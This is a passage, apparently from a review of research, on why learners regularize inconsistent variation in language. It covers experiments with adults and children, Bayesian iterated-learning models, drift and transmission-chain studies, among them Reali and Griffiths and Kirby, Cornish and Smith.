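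Hudson Kam (2019), in *Reconsidering Retrieval Effects on Adult Regularization of Inconsistent Variation in Language*, tested the idea on adults by interfering with learning or retrieval. Interference during learning didn't make them regularize, consistent with Perfors's results, but interference with retrieval during the test did, slightly.

### Comparing load in learning and in production

In *Predictability and Variation in Language Are Differentially Affected by Learning and Production*, Keogh, Kirby and Culbertson (2024) made the same comparison with a simpler language and also asked people what they remembered. Their 173 adults learned names for six animals, each followed by one of two plural markers, "mej" or "huv". Overall, one marker appeared 62.5% of the time and the other 37.5%. For half the participants, every noun had this split. For the rest, four nouns took the more common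 marker seven times out of eight, and the other two took the less common one just as often.

Participants then described the animals by clicking on words and estimated how often each noun had appeared with each marker. Some had to memorize three digits on every trial while learning, some did so while describing the animals, and some had no extra task.

The overall variety of markers fell reliably only in the two groups with load during production. Entropy was 0.95 bits in the input, and in these groups' output it was 0.12 bits lower for the unpredictable language and 0.06 bits lower for the more predictable one. The two drops did not differ significantly. Many people in these groups were unaffected, and a few used only one marker. No group underestimated the overall variety of what it had seen.

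While learning the unpredictable language, people also came to associate particular nouns with particular markers, as their estimates showed, although their input had no such pattern. One participant, who had memorized digits while learning, recalled four nouns as always taking the common marker and one as always taking the rare marker. In the language this person then produced, the markers depended even more on the noun, yet the overall entropy was 0.94 bits, almost the same as in the input. Across the experiment, such patterns increased most in people who memorized digits while learning, though Keogh and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison.

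The production result supports the retrieval explanation, while the learning result shows that regularization doesn't arise only during production. Perfors may have found no effect of load during learning because of how she measured regularization. She counted how often people used the main determiner and whether they kept to one kind of determiner across all nouns. A learner who pairs some nouns with one determiner and some with another can score as inconsistent on both measures.

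Keogh and colleagues explain the production effect with a model of self-priming, in which saying a marker makes a speaker more likely to say it again. Each noun is an urn and each marker a ball. The speaker draws a ball, says that marker, puts the ball back, adds a few more of the same kind and then removes the same number at random. If an urn holds five "mej" balls and three "huv" balls and the speaker adds two each time, saying "mej" raises the chance of saying it next from 62.5% to an average of 70%, while saying "huv" lowers the chance of "mej" to an average of 50%. Whichever marker comes up first therefore gains an advantage. In the best-fitting version, self-priming was absent in most speakers and strong in a minority. Keogh and colleagues chose that version from 126 combinations of settings, so the good fit isn't strong evidence for its details. Without any self-priming, however, the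 simulated speakers showed no significant fall in entropy.

A process like this makes individual speakers more consistent without changing the group's average. In the example, 62.5% of speakers move to 70% and 37.5% move to 50%, so the average stays at 62.5%. That fits the puppet experiment, where the children as a group used the more common word 63% of the time after hearing it 67% of the time. It doesn't fit the study by Austin and colleagues, where five- and six-year-olds used the main determiner far more often than they had heard it. Something must have pushed those children towards the common form in particular. Common forms may be easier to retrieve from the start, or children may expect one form to be the rule.

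It is also unclear whether the load in this experiment made retrieval harder, because both markers were on the screen during every production trial, much as both words were available to the children who chose between sentences. Keogh and colleagues expect a larger effect when people have to recall the words unaided. But adults regularized with both options in front of them, so load may work partly by encouraging people to repeat their last choice.

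### Simple systems and speakers' reasons

A preference for simplicity could explain why learners invent patterns for particular nouns as well as why they drop forms. Culbertson and Kirby (2016), in *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, define this preference as a search for the hypothesis h about the data D that minimizes

−log₂ P(D|h) − log₂ P(h)

The first term is the number of bits the learner still needs to record the data once the hypothesis, such as a grammar, is known. The second is the length in bits of the shortest description of that hypothesis. In the unpredictable language with two plural markers, recording which marker was used takes about 0.95 bits for each of the 48 training examples, or 46 bits in total. If every noun had its own fixed marker, a list of six one-bit entries, one per noun, would replace those 46 bits. If all nouns shared a single marker, the list would need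 only one entry.

But the input contradicts both of these shorter grammars. A rule that allows only "mej" gives zero probability to any sentence with "huv", which makes the first term infinite. The learner can adopt the rule only after forgetting the exceptions or dismissing them as errors, so simplicity can explain regularization only in combination with one of the other explanations. Culbertson and Kirby also acknowledge that no general measure of complexity is computable, which makes it hard to test a preference for simplicity on its own.

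Their argument weakens the case for a bias special to language. A general preference can have effects found only in language if it acts on things that only language has, such as nouns and modifiers. Smith and colleagues describe experiments in which adults who learned a variable word order favoured orders that put all modifiers on the same side of the noun, and children did so more strongly. A learner who prefers patterns with short descriptions would do this without any innate rule about word order. A general preference could also explain why people regularized words more than marbles. That experiment showed that linguistic material makes a difference, but not that people have a separate mechanism for language.

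People's assumptions about speakers also affect whether they regularize. Smith and colleagues report that adults are far more likely to regularize when they can explain the variation as a speaker's errors, which agrees with Chen and Schuler's written experiment on typing mistakes. But such assumptions can't be the whole cause, because in the experiment with plural markers, memorizing digits changed what people produced even though nothing about the supposed speaker had changed. Assuming that the variation had a reason also didn't keep children from losing the distinction between "po" and "dax", because they never discovered the reason.

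### Why the source of the bias matters

A person who has learned the wrong proportions needs more examples or fewer distractions while studying, and extra time to speak won't help. If the person knows the proportions but repeats the easiest form, more examples may change little, and what's needed is an easier speaking task or a reminder of the alternatives. Schwab and colleagues expect regularization to fade as children master the system, and argue that languages would otherwise be much more regular. They accept that learners such as Simon, whose input really was unpredictable, can settle on one form permanently.

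The next generation learns only from what speakers say. If a parent remembers a 60/40 pattern but produces 90/10, the child hears 90/10, just as if the parent had misremembered. A bias can therefore change the language permanently even if it is temporary in each speaker.

To see how far such changes would go, Ferdinand and colleagues used their data to estimate how likely a person was to produce each possible ratio after seeing any given one. They then calculated what a long chain of people, each learning from the last, would eventually produce. The six-marble and one-word tasks had removed almost the same amount of variation in one step, but their long-run results differed. The marble chain would retain an average of 0.43 bits of variation per container and produce completely regular output about 40% of the time. The word chain would retain only 0.16 bits and be completely regular about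 80% of the time. The six-word task, which removed the most variation in one step, would retain 0.24 bits.

The one-word chain becomes so regular because its learners rarely bring back a form that has disappeared. When participants saw a single object with the same name ten times out of ten, none of them ever chose the other name. The chains were calculated from data on single learners rather than run with real participants, and the one-word task had only 32 people for each ratio. The calculations suggest that the long-run outcome depends on both how much variation learners remove and how often they reintroduce it.

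## Mathematical models of passing a pattern from learner to learner

Ferdinand and colleagues used what people did in a single step to estimate where a long chain would end. Mathematical models instead assume a rule of learning and derive what a chain of such learners will produce. Linguists call this kind of transmission iterated learning because each learner learns from the output of an earlier one. In these models, variation can disappear because learners expect regular patterns, because rare variants drop out of small samples by chance, or because learners favour whatever already seems most likely. These causes can produce similar output for a few generations, but they differ in which variant takes over, how fast this happens and whether the amount of data matters.

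### One learner and ten examples

Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, modelled a learner who hears an object named N times with one of two words. Word 1 comes up x times. The learner wants to know θ, the rate at which speakers use word 1, and combines the evidence with a prior, which is what a learner favours before seeing any data. Bayes' rule gives the learner's beliefs after hearing the words, known as the posterior:

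p(θ | x) ∝ θ^x (1 − θ)^(N − x) × p(θ)

For the prior, Reali and Griffiths used a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to a/2:

p(θ) ∝ θ^(a/2 − 1) (1 − θ)^(a/2 − 1)

If a/2 is 1, the learner considers every rate equally likely. If it is above 1, the distribution peaks in the middle, so the learner expects speakers to use both words about equally. If it is below 1, the distribution is U-shaped, so the learner expects speakers to use one word nearly all the time but does not know which.

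Multiplying the two expressions just adds the exponents. The posterior is another Beta distribution, with parameters x + a/2 and N − x + a/2, and its mean is

(x + a/2) / (N + a)

The prior therefore works like a/2 imaginary sightings of each word, added to the real ones.

Suppose the learner hears word 1 seven times out of ten and a/2 is 0.026, the value that best fitted the people Reali and Griffiths tested. The mean is 7.026/10.052, or 0.699, so in a single test this learner would look like a probability matcher. Yet before hearing either word, it gave a probability of about 89% to speakers using one of the words at least 99% of the time. Hearing both words refuted that idea, and the prior has very little influence on which mixture the learner believes in afterwards.

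The prior matters much more when a word is missing from the data. The table compares three learners who each use their posterior mean as their production rate.

| a/2 | Estimated rate of a word heard 7 times in 10 | Estimated rate of a word heard 0 times in 10 | Chance that the missing word returns in the next ten uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | 69.9% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 8.3% | 58% |
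| 5 | 60.0% | 25% | 94% |

The first two learners would be hard to tell apart on mixed input, and with 100 examples even the third would estimate 68%. In a chain, however, a word that has disappeared will probably stay gone with learners of the first kind and soon return with the others. Reali and Griffiths call the first kind of bias weak. It does have only a weak effect on someone who has heard both words, but it is a very strong expectation about language.

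### When learners sample from their beliefs

A learner who has worked out how probable each hypothesis is must still settle on one. The simplest rule to analyse is sampling, in which a learner who thinks language A is ten times as probable as language B adopts A ten times as often. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that a chain of such learners converges to their prior, whatever language the first learner heard. In the argument below, h is a language and d is the data a learner hears.

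1. A learner hears only what the previous speaker produced, so the chance of adopting a language depends on that speaker's language and on nothing earlier. Mathematicians call such a sequence a Markov chain.
2. Suppose that in some generation the probability that the speaker uses language h happens to equal the prior, P(h). The probability that the next learner hears data d is then P(d), the sum of P(d|h)P(h) over all languages.
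3. On hearing d, the learner adopts language h′ with probability P(d|h′)P(h′)/P(d). Multiplying by the probability of hearing d cancels P(d) and leaves P(d|h′)P(h′).
4. Adding this up over everything the learner might have heard gives P(h′), because the probabilities P(d|h′) sum to one. The next generation therefore has the same distribution as the last, which makes the prior a stationary distribution of the chain.
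5. If every language can eventually lead to every other, and the chain doesn't run in a fixed cycle, it has only one stationary distribution and approaches it from any starting point.

In a small example, learners choose between languages A and B, with a prior of 60% for A. Each hears one utterance, which has a 5% chance of pointing to the wrong language. Bayes' rule then implies that a speaker of A has a successor who speaks B 7.9% of the time, while a speaker of B has a successor who speaks A 11.8% of the time. Switches in the two directions balance when A's probability is 11.8/(11.8 + 7.9), or 60%. Any initial distance from 60% shrinks by about a fifth per generation. If each learner hears three utterances instead, transmission is more faithful and the distance shrinks by only 3% per generation, but the end point is still 60%. The bottleneck, meaning the limited amount of data that passes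 from one generation to the next, affects how long convergence takes but not the result.

The University of Edinburgh's *Simulating Language 2015, lecture 13 pre-reading* (2015) explains that when a chain converges, the proportion of time its language spends in each state settles down, though the language may still change from time to time. With the two words and a/2 at 0.026, learners in the long run would use a single word for all ten namings about 93% of the time. Occasionally the other word would take over.

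Because this prior is symmetrical, each word would eventually dominate half the time, but reaching that point takes many generations. If a chain starts at 70/30, the leading word's expected advantage over an even split shrinks by about half a percent per generation, so it takes about 134 generations to halve. Most of the variety within a chain disappears long before that. A researcher who followed many such chains for ten generations would see variety collapse within them while the average across them barely changed.

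The proof requires that all learners have the same prior and are right about how speakers produce data. Otherwise the terms in step 3 don't cancel. A person who remembers the proportions correctly but overuses the common form breaks the second condition, and so does a language model that writes at a temperature below 1. The theorem describes bias in learning, but much of the experimental evidence on adults points to bias in production.

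The proof also fails if learners can get stuck. Griffiths and Kalish give the example of two languages, either of which every later learner would keep once one learner had chosen it. The language the chain ends in then depends on where it started. Learners who copy proportions exactly (a = 0) can also get stuck, because a word whose frequency drops to zero can never return.

### Losing variants by chance

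Even when learners reproduce the probabilities they hear, with no preference for regularity or anything else, their language becomes regular. A learner who hears word 1 a fraction p of the time uses it with probability p. In N uses, the actual share will usually be a little above or below p, and the next learner takes this accidental share as the new p. Biologists call this process drift when it happens to genes.

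The average doesn't change, since errors in both directions are equally large. Variety does. One way to measure it is the chance that two uses picked at random (with replacement) are different words, 2p(1 − p). The new share p′ has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/N, from which it follows that

expected 2p′(1 − p′) = 2p(1 − p) × (1 − 1/N)

With ten examples per generation, the expected variation falls by a tenth each generation, so about 66% (0.9⁴) remains after four. In a chain that started at 70/30, the chance that two random uses differ would fall from 42% to about 28% over those four generations. Losing half the variation takes seven generations with ten examples per generation, 69 with 100, and almost 700 with 1,000.

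Eventually only one word is left. The chance that it is word 1 equals word 1's original share, so if many chains start at 70/30, seven in ten will end with only word 1. Dediu (2009) simulated this kind of neutral learning in *Genetic biasing through cultural transmission*. All 20 chains began evenly balanced between two values of a linguistic feature and became uniform after an average of about 1,500 generations. Seven chains settled on one value and 13 on the other, which is compatible with chance.

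Drift is therefore the baseline for any experiment on iterated learning. If each generation passes on ten examples, drift alone would remove about a third of the variation in four generations, so a loss of that size is no evidence that learners prefer regularity. A faster loss would be evidence of a preference, as would an average that moves in the same direction across many chains.

Reali and Griffiths proved that a chain of learners who use their posterior mean is exactly equivalent to the Wright–Fisher model of population genetics. In that model, each new generation of N gene copies is a random draw from the last, and each copy has a small chance of mutating. The prior takes the place of mutation, at a rate of (a/2)/(N + a), which is about 0.26% for ten examples and a/2 = 0.026.

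Even when the prior is U-shaped, and so favours regularity, the posterior mean always lies slightly closer to an even split than the data do, as with 0.699 against 0.7. On average, these learners therefore make the pattern less regular, and any increase in regularity comes from chance, or drift. A small a only keeps the pull towards the middle weak enough for drift to outweigh it. Using results from genetics, Reali and Griffiths give the long-run distribution of θ as approximately another Beta distribution, with both parameters equal to a/(1 + a/N). It is U-shaped only if a is less than N/(N − 1), which is about 1.11 for ten examples. A learner with a/2 = 0.75, or a = 1.5, has a U-shaped prior and so expects regularity, but a chain of such learners would spend most of its time near the middle.

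Learners who sample from their beliefs add a second source of randomness, because each draws a rate at random from the posterior before producing any words. When a is tiny and each learner sees ten examples, they lose about 18% of the expected variation per generation, instead of the 10% lost without this extra draw, and keep about 45% after four generations. In this model, a chain of samplers therefore converges to its regular prior mostly through drift, losing variants at random and rarely regaining them.

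### Choosing the likeliest option

Convergence to the prior puzzled researchers who had been simulating the evolution of language since the 1990s. According to the theorem, the amount of data should not affect the outcome, but in their simulations it was decisive. Regular languages emerged when there was a bottleneck, meaning that learners heard few examples. A regular rule survives if the learner hears a single instance of it, but an irregular form is lost unless the learner hears that exact form.

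In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths traced the discrepancy to how learners choose a language. Their learners always pick the one with the highest posterior probability (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, rule). Each of the model's 256 possible languages assigns four meanings to four classes, much as a language might give each of four verbs one of four past-tense endings. The learners' prior only slightly favours regular languages, making each fully regular language 1.7 times as probable as each fully irregular one. Speakers make mistakes 5% of the time. The table sums the probabilities that Dowman and colleagues give for individual languages.

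| Type of language | Share in the prior | After many generations, 10 examples each | 6 examples each | 3 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four verbs take the same ending | 2.3% | 58% | 70% | 84% |
| Three verbs share an ending | 21.4% | 36% | 27% | 16% |
| All others | 76.3% | 6% | 3% | 0.5% |

Samplers with the same prior would speak a fully regular language 2.3% of the time, however many examples they heard.

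The reason is clear when a learner has heard three of the four verbs, all with the same ending. Four languages fit the data equally well, one for each ending the last verb might take, so the choice depends on the prior, which makes the regular language 1.3 times as probable as each of the other three. A learner who samples languages in proportion to their probability would choose the regular one 30% of the time. A learner who picks the most probable language would choose it every time, even if it were only 1.01 times as probable. Fewer examples leave more verbs unheard, which makes ties more common. A learner misses any given verb about 6% of the time with ten examples and 42% of the time with three.

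The strength of the preference therefore hardly matters, as long as there is some preference to magnify. Kirby's lecture slides, *Simulating Language 8*, compare two priors. Under one, a fully regular language is 24 times as probable as a fully irregular one, and under the other only about 1.16 times as probable, but the long-run results look the same. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) concludes that researchers can't infer the strength of people's innate biases from the regularity of their languages. A strong enough prior would still make a difference, because it would lead learners to dismiss clear evidence as a speaker's mistake.

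When Dowman and colleagues made some meanings in the model more common than others, the common ones were more often irregular, because learners nearly always heard them. This matches real languages such as English, where the ten most common verbs all have irregular past tenses.

Sampling and picking the likeliest option are the two ends of a scale. As Dediu describes, Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths extended the model in 2007 to learners who adopt a hypothesis with probability proportional to

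(P(d|h) P(h))^r

When r = 1, the learner samples a hypothesis. As r grows, the learner chooses the most likely hypothesis more often, and in the limit it always does.

A case without noise or drift shows the effect of the power r. Suppose one variant has a 60% share, and each generation learns the share exactly, raises the probabilities to the power r and rescales them to sum to 1. The odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, become 1.5^r after one generation. If r = 2, the odds over the first four generations are 2.25, 5.06, 25.6 and 657, which correspond to shares of 69%, 84%, 96% and 99.8%. After n generations the odds are 1.5 to the power rⁿ, so the exponent grows exponentially when r > 1. If r = 1, the share stays at 60%.

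The power rule favors whichever variant is already ahead. With squaring, a variant that starts at 40% falls to 31%, 16%, 4% and 0.2% over four generations. One that starts at 51% passes 99% in seven generations, even though it is no better than its rival. An exact tie would last indefinitely in this calculation, but if learners had limited data, drift would soon break the tie, and the power rule would then enlarge the accidental lead.

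Sampling from a language model at temperature T applies the same rule with r = 1/T, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds. Preference training can also act like a power above 1, if judges favour answers that were already more probable. But temperature applies the power to outputs, while Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths applied it to whole hypotheses, so the results can differ. For example, a learner might think it 75% likely that speakers use a word 60% of the time, and 25% likely that they use it half the time. Squaring the odds between these beliefs raises the first to 90%, but a learner who adopts it still uses the word 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would instead raise the learner's use of the word to 69%. Sharpening beliefs makes output more regular only if the favoured hypotheses are regular, as they were in the model with four verbs, where every language gave each verb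 a single ending.

Which rule people follow is an open question. Dowman and colleagues point out that choosing the likeliest language gives a learner the best chance of matching the previous speaker. Dediu cites work by Kenny Smith and Simon Kirby, who found that natural selection would let learners of this kind displace samplers. But Reali and Griffiths found that sampling predicted their participants' behaviour better than the alternative they tried. They called this alternative MAP, but their formula gives the posterior mean, which doesn't magnify anything. A learner who really picked the most probable rate would estimate 75% after hearing a word seven times in ten, and 0.3% after hearing it once in ten. Reali and Griffiths also note that they did not test powers between the two extremes, so their comparison gives little evidence about whether people sharpen moderately.

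### Learning from several teachers

The models so far give each learner one teacher, which simplifies the mathematics but is unlike the way people learn to speak. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, gave learners several. In his simplest case, the population is infinitely large and there are two grammars. Learners start with a prior of 60% for the first grammar and hear three utterances, each with a 5% chance of error. They then choose a grammar at random, in proportion to its probability given what they heard. If each learns from one randomly chosen member of the previous generation, the first grammar's share of the population settles at 60%, as the theorem requires. If the three utterances can come from three different people, the share rises to 98%.

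This happens because learners have to pick a single grammar even when the data are mixed. Smith's learner assumes that everyone speaks the same grammar. If it hears two utterances of one grammar and one of the other, it treats the odd one as an error rather than concluding that two thirds of people speak the first grammar. Since errors are rare, the majority grammar is 19 times as likely as the minority one to have produced these data. Learners therefore adopt the majority grammar more often than they hear it, and its lead grows every generation. A grammar that starts with a 60% share gains about four percentage points in one generation.

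The starting point now matters, unlike in single chains of samplers. The first grammar takes over if its starting share is above about 45%. Below that, the second takes over, even though the prior favours the first. More data also strengthens the effect, whereas Dowman and colleagues found that less data did. If the two grammars start with equal shares and the first has a prior of 51%, its final share is 55% when learners hear two utterances, 98% when they hear three and 99.7% when they hear five. The number of teachers also matters. If learners hear six utterances from one teacher, the first grammar's final share equals its prior of 60%, but if the six are divided between two teachers, its final share is 99.3%.

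In a richer version with 27 languages, the final distribution didn't rank the languages in the same order as the prior. Some languages that learners considered fairly probable ended up rarer than ones they considered least probable, because similar but more regular languages displaced them. Smith warns that the results depend on learners having to choose one grammar, and suggests that learners who know that their teachers may differ could behave quite differently.

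Later work by Smith and colleagues supports this warning. They applied the Beta model, in which a learner can believe that the language is a mixture, to two plural markers that vary unpredictably on three nouns. Each simulated speaker marked each noun six times. The prior was U-shaped, with a/2 = 0.26. They attribute this figure to Reali and Griffiths, who report 0.026, but they say the result also holds for much stronger biases. When learners pooled the output of two, five or ten speakers, the language became regular more slowly than in chains with one speaker per generation. With ten speakers, the original proportions were largely intact after five generations.

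The drift formula explains much of this slowing. If ten speakers each mark a noun six times, they provide 60 examples instead of six, so neutral copying would lose under 2% of the variation per generation instead of 17%. Other speakers' usage also tends to offset one speaker's accidental overuse of a marker. When each learner followed one particular speaker from the previous generation, as people might follow someone of their own gender or class, usage within each line of speakers became regular as fast as in a single chain. But different lines settled on different patterns, so the population as a whole stayed varied.

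Having many teachers can therefore speed up regularization or slow it down, depending on how the learner treats mixed data. A learner who has to explain the data with one uniform grammar turns a small majority into a large one, while a learner who estimates proportions gets a better estimate from more teachers.

Dediu simulated maximizers, learners who pick the likeliest hypothesis. In chains with one learner per generation, they exaggerated their bias, as expected. According to the equation he fitted to his simulations, a prior centred on 70%, with a variance of 0.02, would produce a language that used the favoured form about 81% of the time, compared with 70% for samplers. He then put two learners in each generation, both learning from the previous pair. Pairs of maximizers still exaggerated their biases, and their shared language went beyond the stronger of the two in 99% of cases. But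 when he paired a maximizer with a sampler, the chain behaved like one made up of samplers.

In Dediu's most realistic simulation, people lived in 100 neighbouring regions, were born and died at different times, and learned mostly from their mothers but also from their group and its neighbours. Populations of only maximizers were indistinguishable from populations of samplers. A shared prior centred on 70% produced a language at about 70%. Dediu could not say which of the added features removed the amplification. His learners, like those in the Beta model, can represent a language as a mixture, which may be why he saw nothing like the takeovers in Smith's populations.

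### Learners with different biases

People also differ in what they expect. In some models, a mixed population ends up roughly at the average of its members' biases. Dediu's pairs of samplers with different priors, for example, tended to settle in between, and pairing a biased learner with an unbiased one reduced the effect of the bias by a little under half.

*When extremists win* (Navarro and colleagues, 2018) reports simulations and an experiment in which the learners with the most extreme biases often distorted the outcome of passing a pattern from learner to learner. The outcome could resemble neither any individual's behaviour nor the group's average.

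A variation on the Beta model shows how this can happen. Half of the learners, the stubborn ones, expect people to follow a certain rule 10% of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen ten examples. The other half, the flexible ones, expect 70%, but only as firmly as if they had seen two. A chain of only stubborn learners would average 10% in the long run, and a chain of only flexible learners 70%. In a mixed chain, each generation is one learner, chosen at random from the two kinds, who sees ten examples from the one before. A stubborn learner who is shown a rate of p produces p/2 + 5% on average, while a flexible one produces 5p/6 + 11.7%. The long-run average of the mixed chain is the value of p that equals the mean of these two responses, which is 25%, well below the 40% halfway between the two groups. The average is closer to the stubborn learners' expectation because they replace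 half of what they receive with it, while flexible learners pass on most of what they receive, including the effects of a stubborn learner several generations back.

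## Transmission chains with people

In a transmission chain, researchers teach a pattern to one person, test that person, and use the answers to teach the next. Participants usually don't know they are part of a chain and simply try to reproduce what they saw. To tell whether a loss of variety reflects a preference, researchers have to compare it with the loss expected from drift alone.

### Names and coin flips

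Reali and Griffiths first tested single learners. Thirty Berkeley students saw six moving objects ten times each and learned their names. Each object had two names, which appeared in a different ratio for each object, from 5:5 to 0:10. The students then named every object ten times by choosing between its two names. When the rarer name had appeared 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 times, they chose it an average of 0.3, 0.9, 1.6, 3.6, 4.7 and 5.0 times, respectively. Only six of the 30 students were completely regular, using a single name for each object.

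Reali and Griffiths concluded that any bias towards regularity was too weak to see in one generation. But averaging may have hidden it, as it did in the very similar six-word task that Ferdinand and colleagues later used.

Fifty other students then formed ten chains of five. The first person in each chain had the same training as before, and each later person learned from the names the previous one had chosen. By the fourth generation, every chain used a single name for each object.

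That is much faster than drift. At the start, 50 of the 60 objects across the ten families had two names in use. If learners had copied the proportions they saw, with random variation from choosing only ten names at a time, only about a third of those 50 would have had a single name by the fourth generation. The Beta model with the best-fitting prior (a/2 = 0.026) comes closer but still predicts too little regularization. In that model, a chain of learners who sample from their beliefs would make only about half of the 50 regular in that time.

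One likely reason is that the model treats every object separately, while a person can decide to be consistent about all six at once. If one student in five does this, as in the first experiment, about six chains in ten will include such a student within four generations. Everyone after that student sees only one name per object. A few very consistent people can therefore make a chain regular even if most people in it roughly match probabilities.

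To check that the procedure didn't itself create regularity, Reali and Griffiths ran another ten families of five with coin flips. Participants first made predictions about dice and cards. They then watched ten coin flips and predicted the next ten without feedback. The first person in each family saw nine heads and one tail or the reverse, because the experimenter secretly swapped an ordinary coin for one with two heads or two tails. In nine of the ten families, the predictions moved towards an even split. Drift would instead have left about seven families in ten with only one outcome after five generations.

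The best-fitting single prior for coins had a/2 = 4.38, which favours a balanced coin. A learner with this prior who sees one head in ten flips expects heads about 29% of the time. But in the tenth family, the first person saw nine tails and one head and predicted ten tails, and later members also made extreme predictions. A mixed prior, with 95% of its weight on an almost perfectly fair coin and 5% on a U-shaped prior, fitted the results significantly better. This mixture suits people who think the coin is probably fair but might be a trick coin. The evidence for the U-shaped part comes mostly from one family.

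The coin result shows that chains don't make everything more regular. Language may not explain the difference between the coin and naming results, though, because the naming task was also harder and participants already knew how coins behave.

### Different starting points, the same result

In the Berkeley experiment, learners had no reason to favor one name over another, so drift and a preference for consistency would both lead to one name per object, differing mainly in speed. The two are easier to tell apart when learners prefer a particular pattern, because drift doesn't consistently move toward any one pattern.

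An earlier experiment used a task of this kind with 288 psychology students in Louisiana. On each trial, a student saw a horizontal bar and guessed the height of the vertical bar that went with it. During training, the student then saw the correct height. For the first students, the correct height rose in a straight line with the width, fell in a straight line, followed a U-shaped curve, or had no pattern. Each of these four starting conditions began eight chains of nine students, and each student's test answers became the correct answers in the next student's training.

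In 28 of the 32 families, the students ended up with a rising straight line. Three families ended with a falling line, and one did not settle on any pattern. Earlier studies had shown that people find rising lines easiest to learn and tend to guess them first, so the researchers could predict the result from what they knew about single learners. Families that started with a U-shaped curve or random dots arrived at the same line too often for chance to explain.

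The starting point still had some influence. All eight families that began with a falling line passed it on for at least one generation, and two kept it to the end. In a chain of Bayesian learners who sample from their beliefs, the starting point should eventually stop mattering, but nine generations may be too few to see whether the same is true of people.

### Variation that becomes predictable

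A language can also become regular without losing any of its forms. Smith and Wonnacott (2010), in *Eliminating unpredictable variation through iterated learning*, taught 65 students short typed sentences such as "glim cow fip" ("the cows move"). Two plural markers, "fip" and "tay", followed the nouns for cow, pig, giraffe and rabbit. In the starting language, one marker appeared on 75% of each noun's plurals and the other on 25%. Fifty of the students formed ten chains of five, and 15 learned the starting language on their own.

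After five generations, three chains used only one marker. Six others still used both, but the noun determined which one. In a typical language, cows and pigs took "fip" while rabbits and giraffes took "tay". Only one chain still had any unpredictable variation. Across all ten chains, the frequency of the marker that started out more common did not change significantly.

The table shows why researchers need two measures to tell these outcomes apart.

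| Language | Overall entropy | Entropy once the noun is known |
|---|---|---|
| Every noun takes "fip" 75% of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Every noun always takes "fip" | 0 | 0 |
| Three nouns always take "fip", one always takes "tay" | 0.81 bits | 0 |

The second language has lost one marker. The third keeps both, and a learner can reproduce them without error, but only by remembering which noun takes which. Overall entropy is the same in the first and third languages, so a researcher who measured only that would miss the change.

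Smith and Wonnacott attribute the difference from the Berkeley experiment to context. Reali and Griffiths showed each object alone with its own two names, so the choice of name had nothing to depend on. Still, in both experiments, nearly every object or noun ended up with one form. The nouns shared the same two markers, though, so different nouns could keep different markers.

Drift can produce this pattern too, because each student used each noun in the plural only four times. The computer then tripled these answers to make the next student's training, so four accidental uses of "fip" with "cow" became twelve out of twelve. If each noun drifted separately, all four would eventually take the same marker in about 32% of chains, close to the three in ten that Smith and Wonnacott observed. The speed of the change is better evidence of a bias. Nine in ten chains became fully predictable within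 five generations, whereas drift alone would produce about four in ten.

The first learner's contribution also looks larger than it was. Across the ten chains, the entropy of the marker given the noun fell by an average of 0.42 bits in the first generation. A learner who chose markers at random in the 75/25 proportion would show a drop of about 0.22 bits, because four uses of each noun are too few to reproduce that split reliably. Smith and Wonnacott tested for this by shuffling each person's markers among the nouns. Only three of the ten first learners had paired markers with nouns more consistently than chance would explain, compared with six of the seven final learners who still used both markers. But this test can't rule out drift that built up over earlier generations.

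A second experiment, with eight chains and 40 people, is more convincing on this point. Each person used every plural 12 times, so nothing needed to be copied, and the results were the same. With that much output, drift alone would leave about 65% of the expected variation for each noun after five generations, compared with 24% in the first experiment.

### When the language also has to be useful

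If learners were the only influence on a language, a single word for everything would be ideal, since nobody could forget it. Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, showed that chains can come close to this. They made 27 pictures by combining three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement, and gave each a random name such as "kihemiwi". In four chains of ten people, each person studied names for about half the pictures and then named all 27. Many participants didn't notice that some pictures in the test were new.

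By the tenth generation, each language had only two to five words left. In one chain, "tuge" meant anything moving horizontally and "poi" anything moving in a spiral, while bouncing objects had three names that depended on their shape. This system had appeared by the eighth generation and didn't change afterwards. In some chains, people reproduced the previous person's language perfectly, including words for pictures they had never studied. The languages had become easy to learn but ambiguous. For example, "poi" could mean a blue spiralling square or a red spiralling triangle.

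Kirby and colleagues then repeated the experiment with one change. If someone had used the same word for several pictures, the next person saw it with only one of them. The learners had no new instructions, but a word with several meanings could no longer spread easily. The languages kept far more words and still became easier to learn. In one chain, nearly every word had three parts, one each for colour, shape and movement. Someone who knew the parts could name a picture they had never seen, and the name would distinguish it from the others.

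Removing duplicates by computer is a crude substitute for a listener who needs to know which picture the speaker means. In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) had pairs of people learn a language and use it to communicate with each other, and new pairs learned from what earlier pairs had produced. The languages developed words with reusable parts only when they were both passed to new learners and used to communicate. When new people kept learning the language but never used it to communicate, it shrank to a few ambiguous words. When the same pair kept communicating and no new learners arrived, each picture kept its own unrelated name.

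Real communication has held up better than the filter. In *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World*, Carr, Smith and colleagues (2016) replaced the 27 pictures with random triangles, which have no obvious categories. In chains without any need to communicate, 48 starting words shrank to six or seven, and in one chain to the single word "mika". Filtering out duplicates failed to produce words with meaningful parts, but communication between partners produced some internal structure. Carr and colleagues suggest that the filter may have worked in 2008 only because the pictures already had three clear properties for words to describe.

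The language a chain ends up with depends on what reaches the next generation as well as on what learners find easy. In the 2008 experiments, similar learners produced ambiguous or structured languages, depending on which examples the researchers removed.

### Partners and several teachers

Conversation can also make a language more regular directly. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment by Amy Perfors in which adults learned a language with one ending on about 60% of its labels. They roughly matched this rate when asked to reproduce the language, but used the ending about 80% of the time when asked to produce the same labels as another participant they couldn't interact with. The instruction to match may have encouraged them to choose the obvious answer, or made them worry less about copying the original language.

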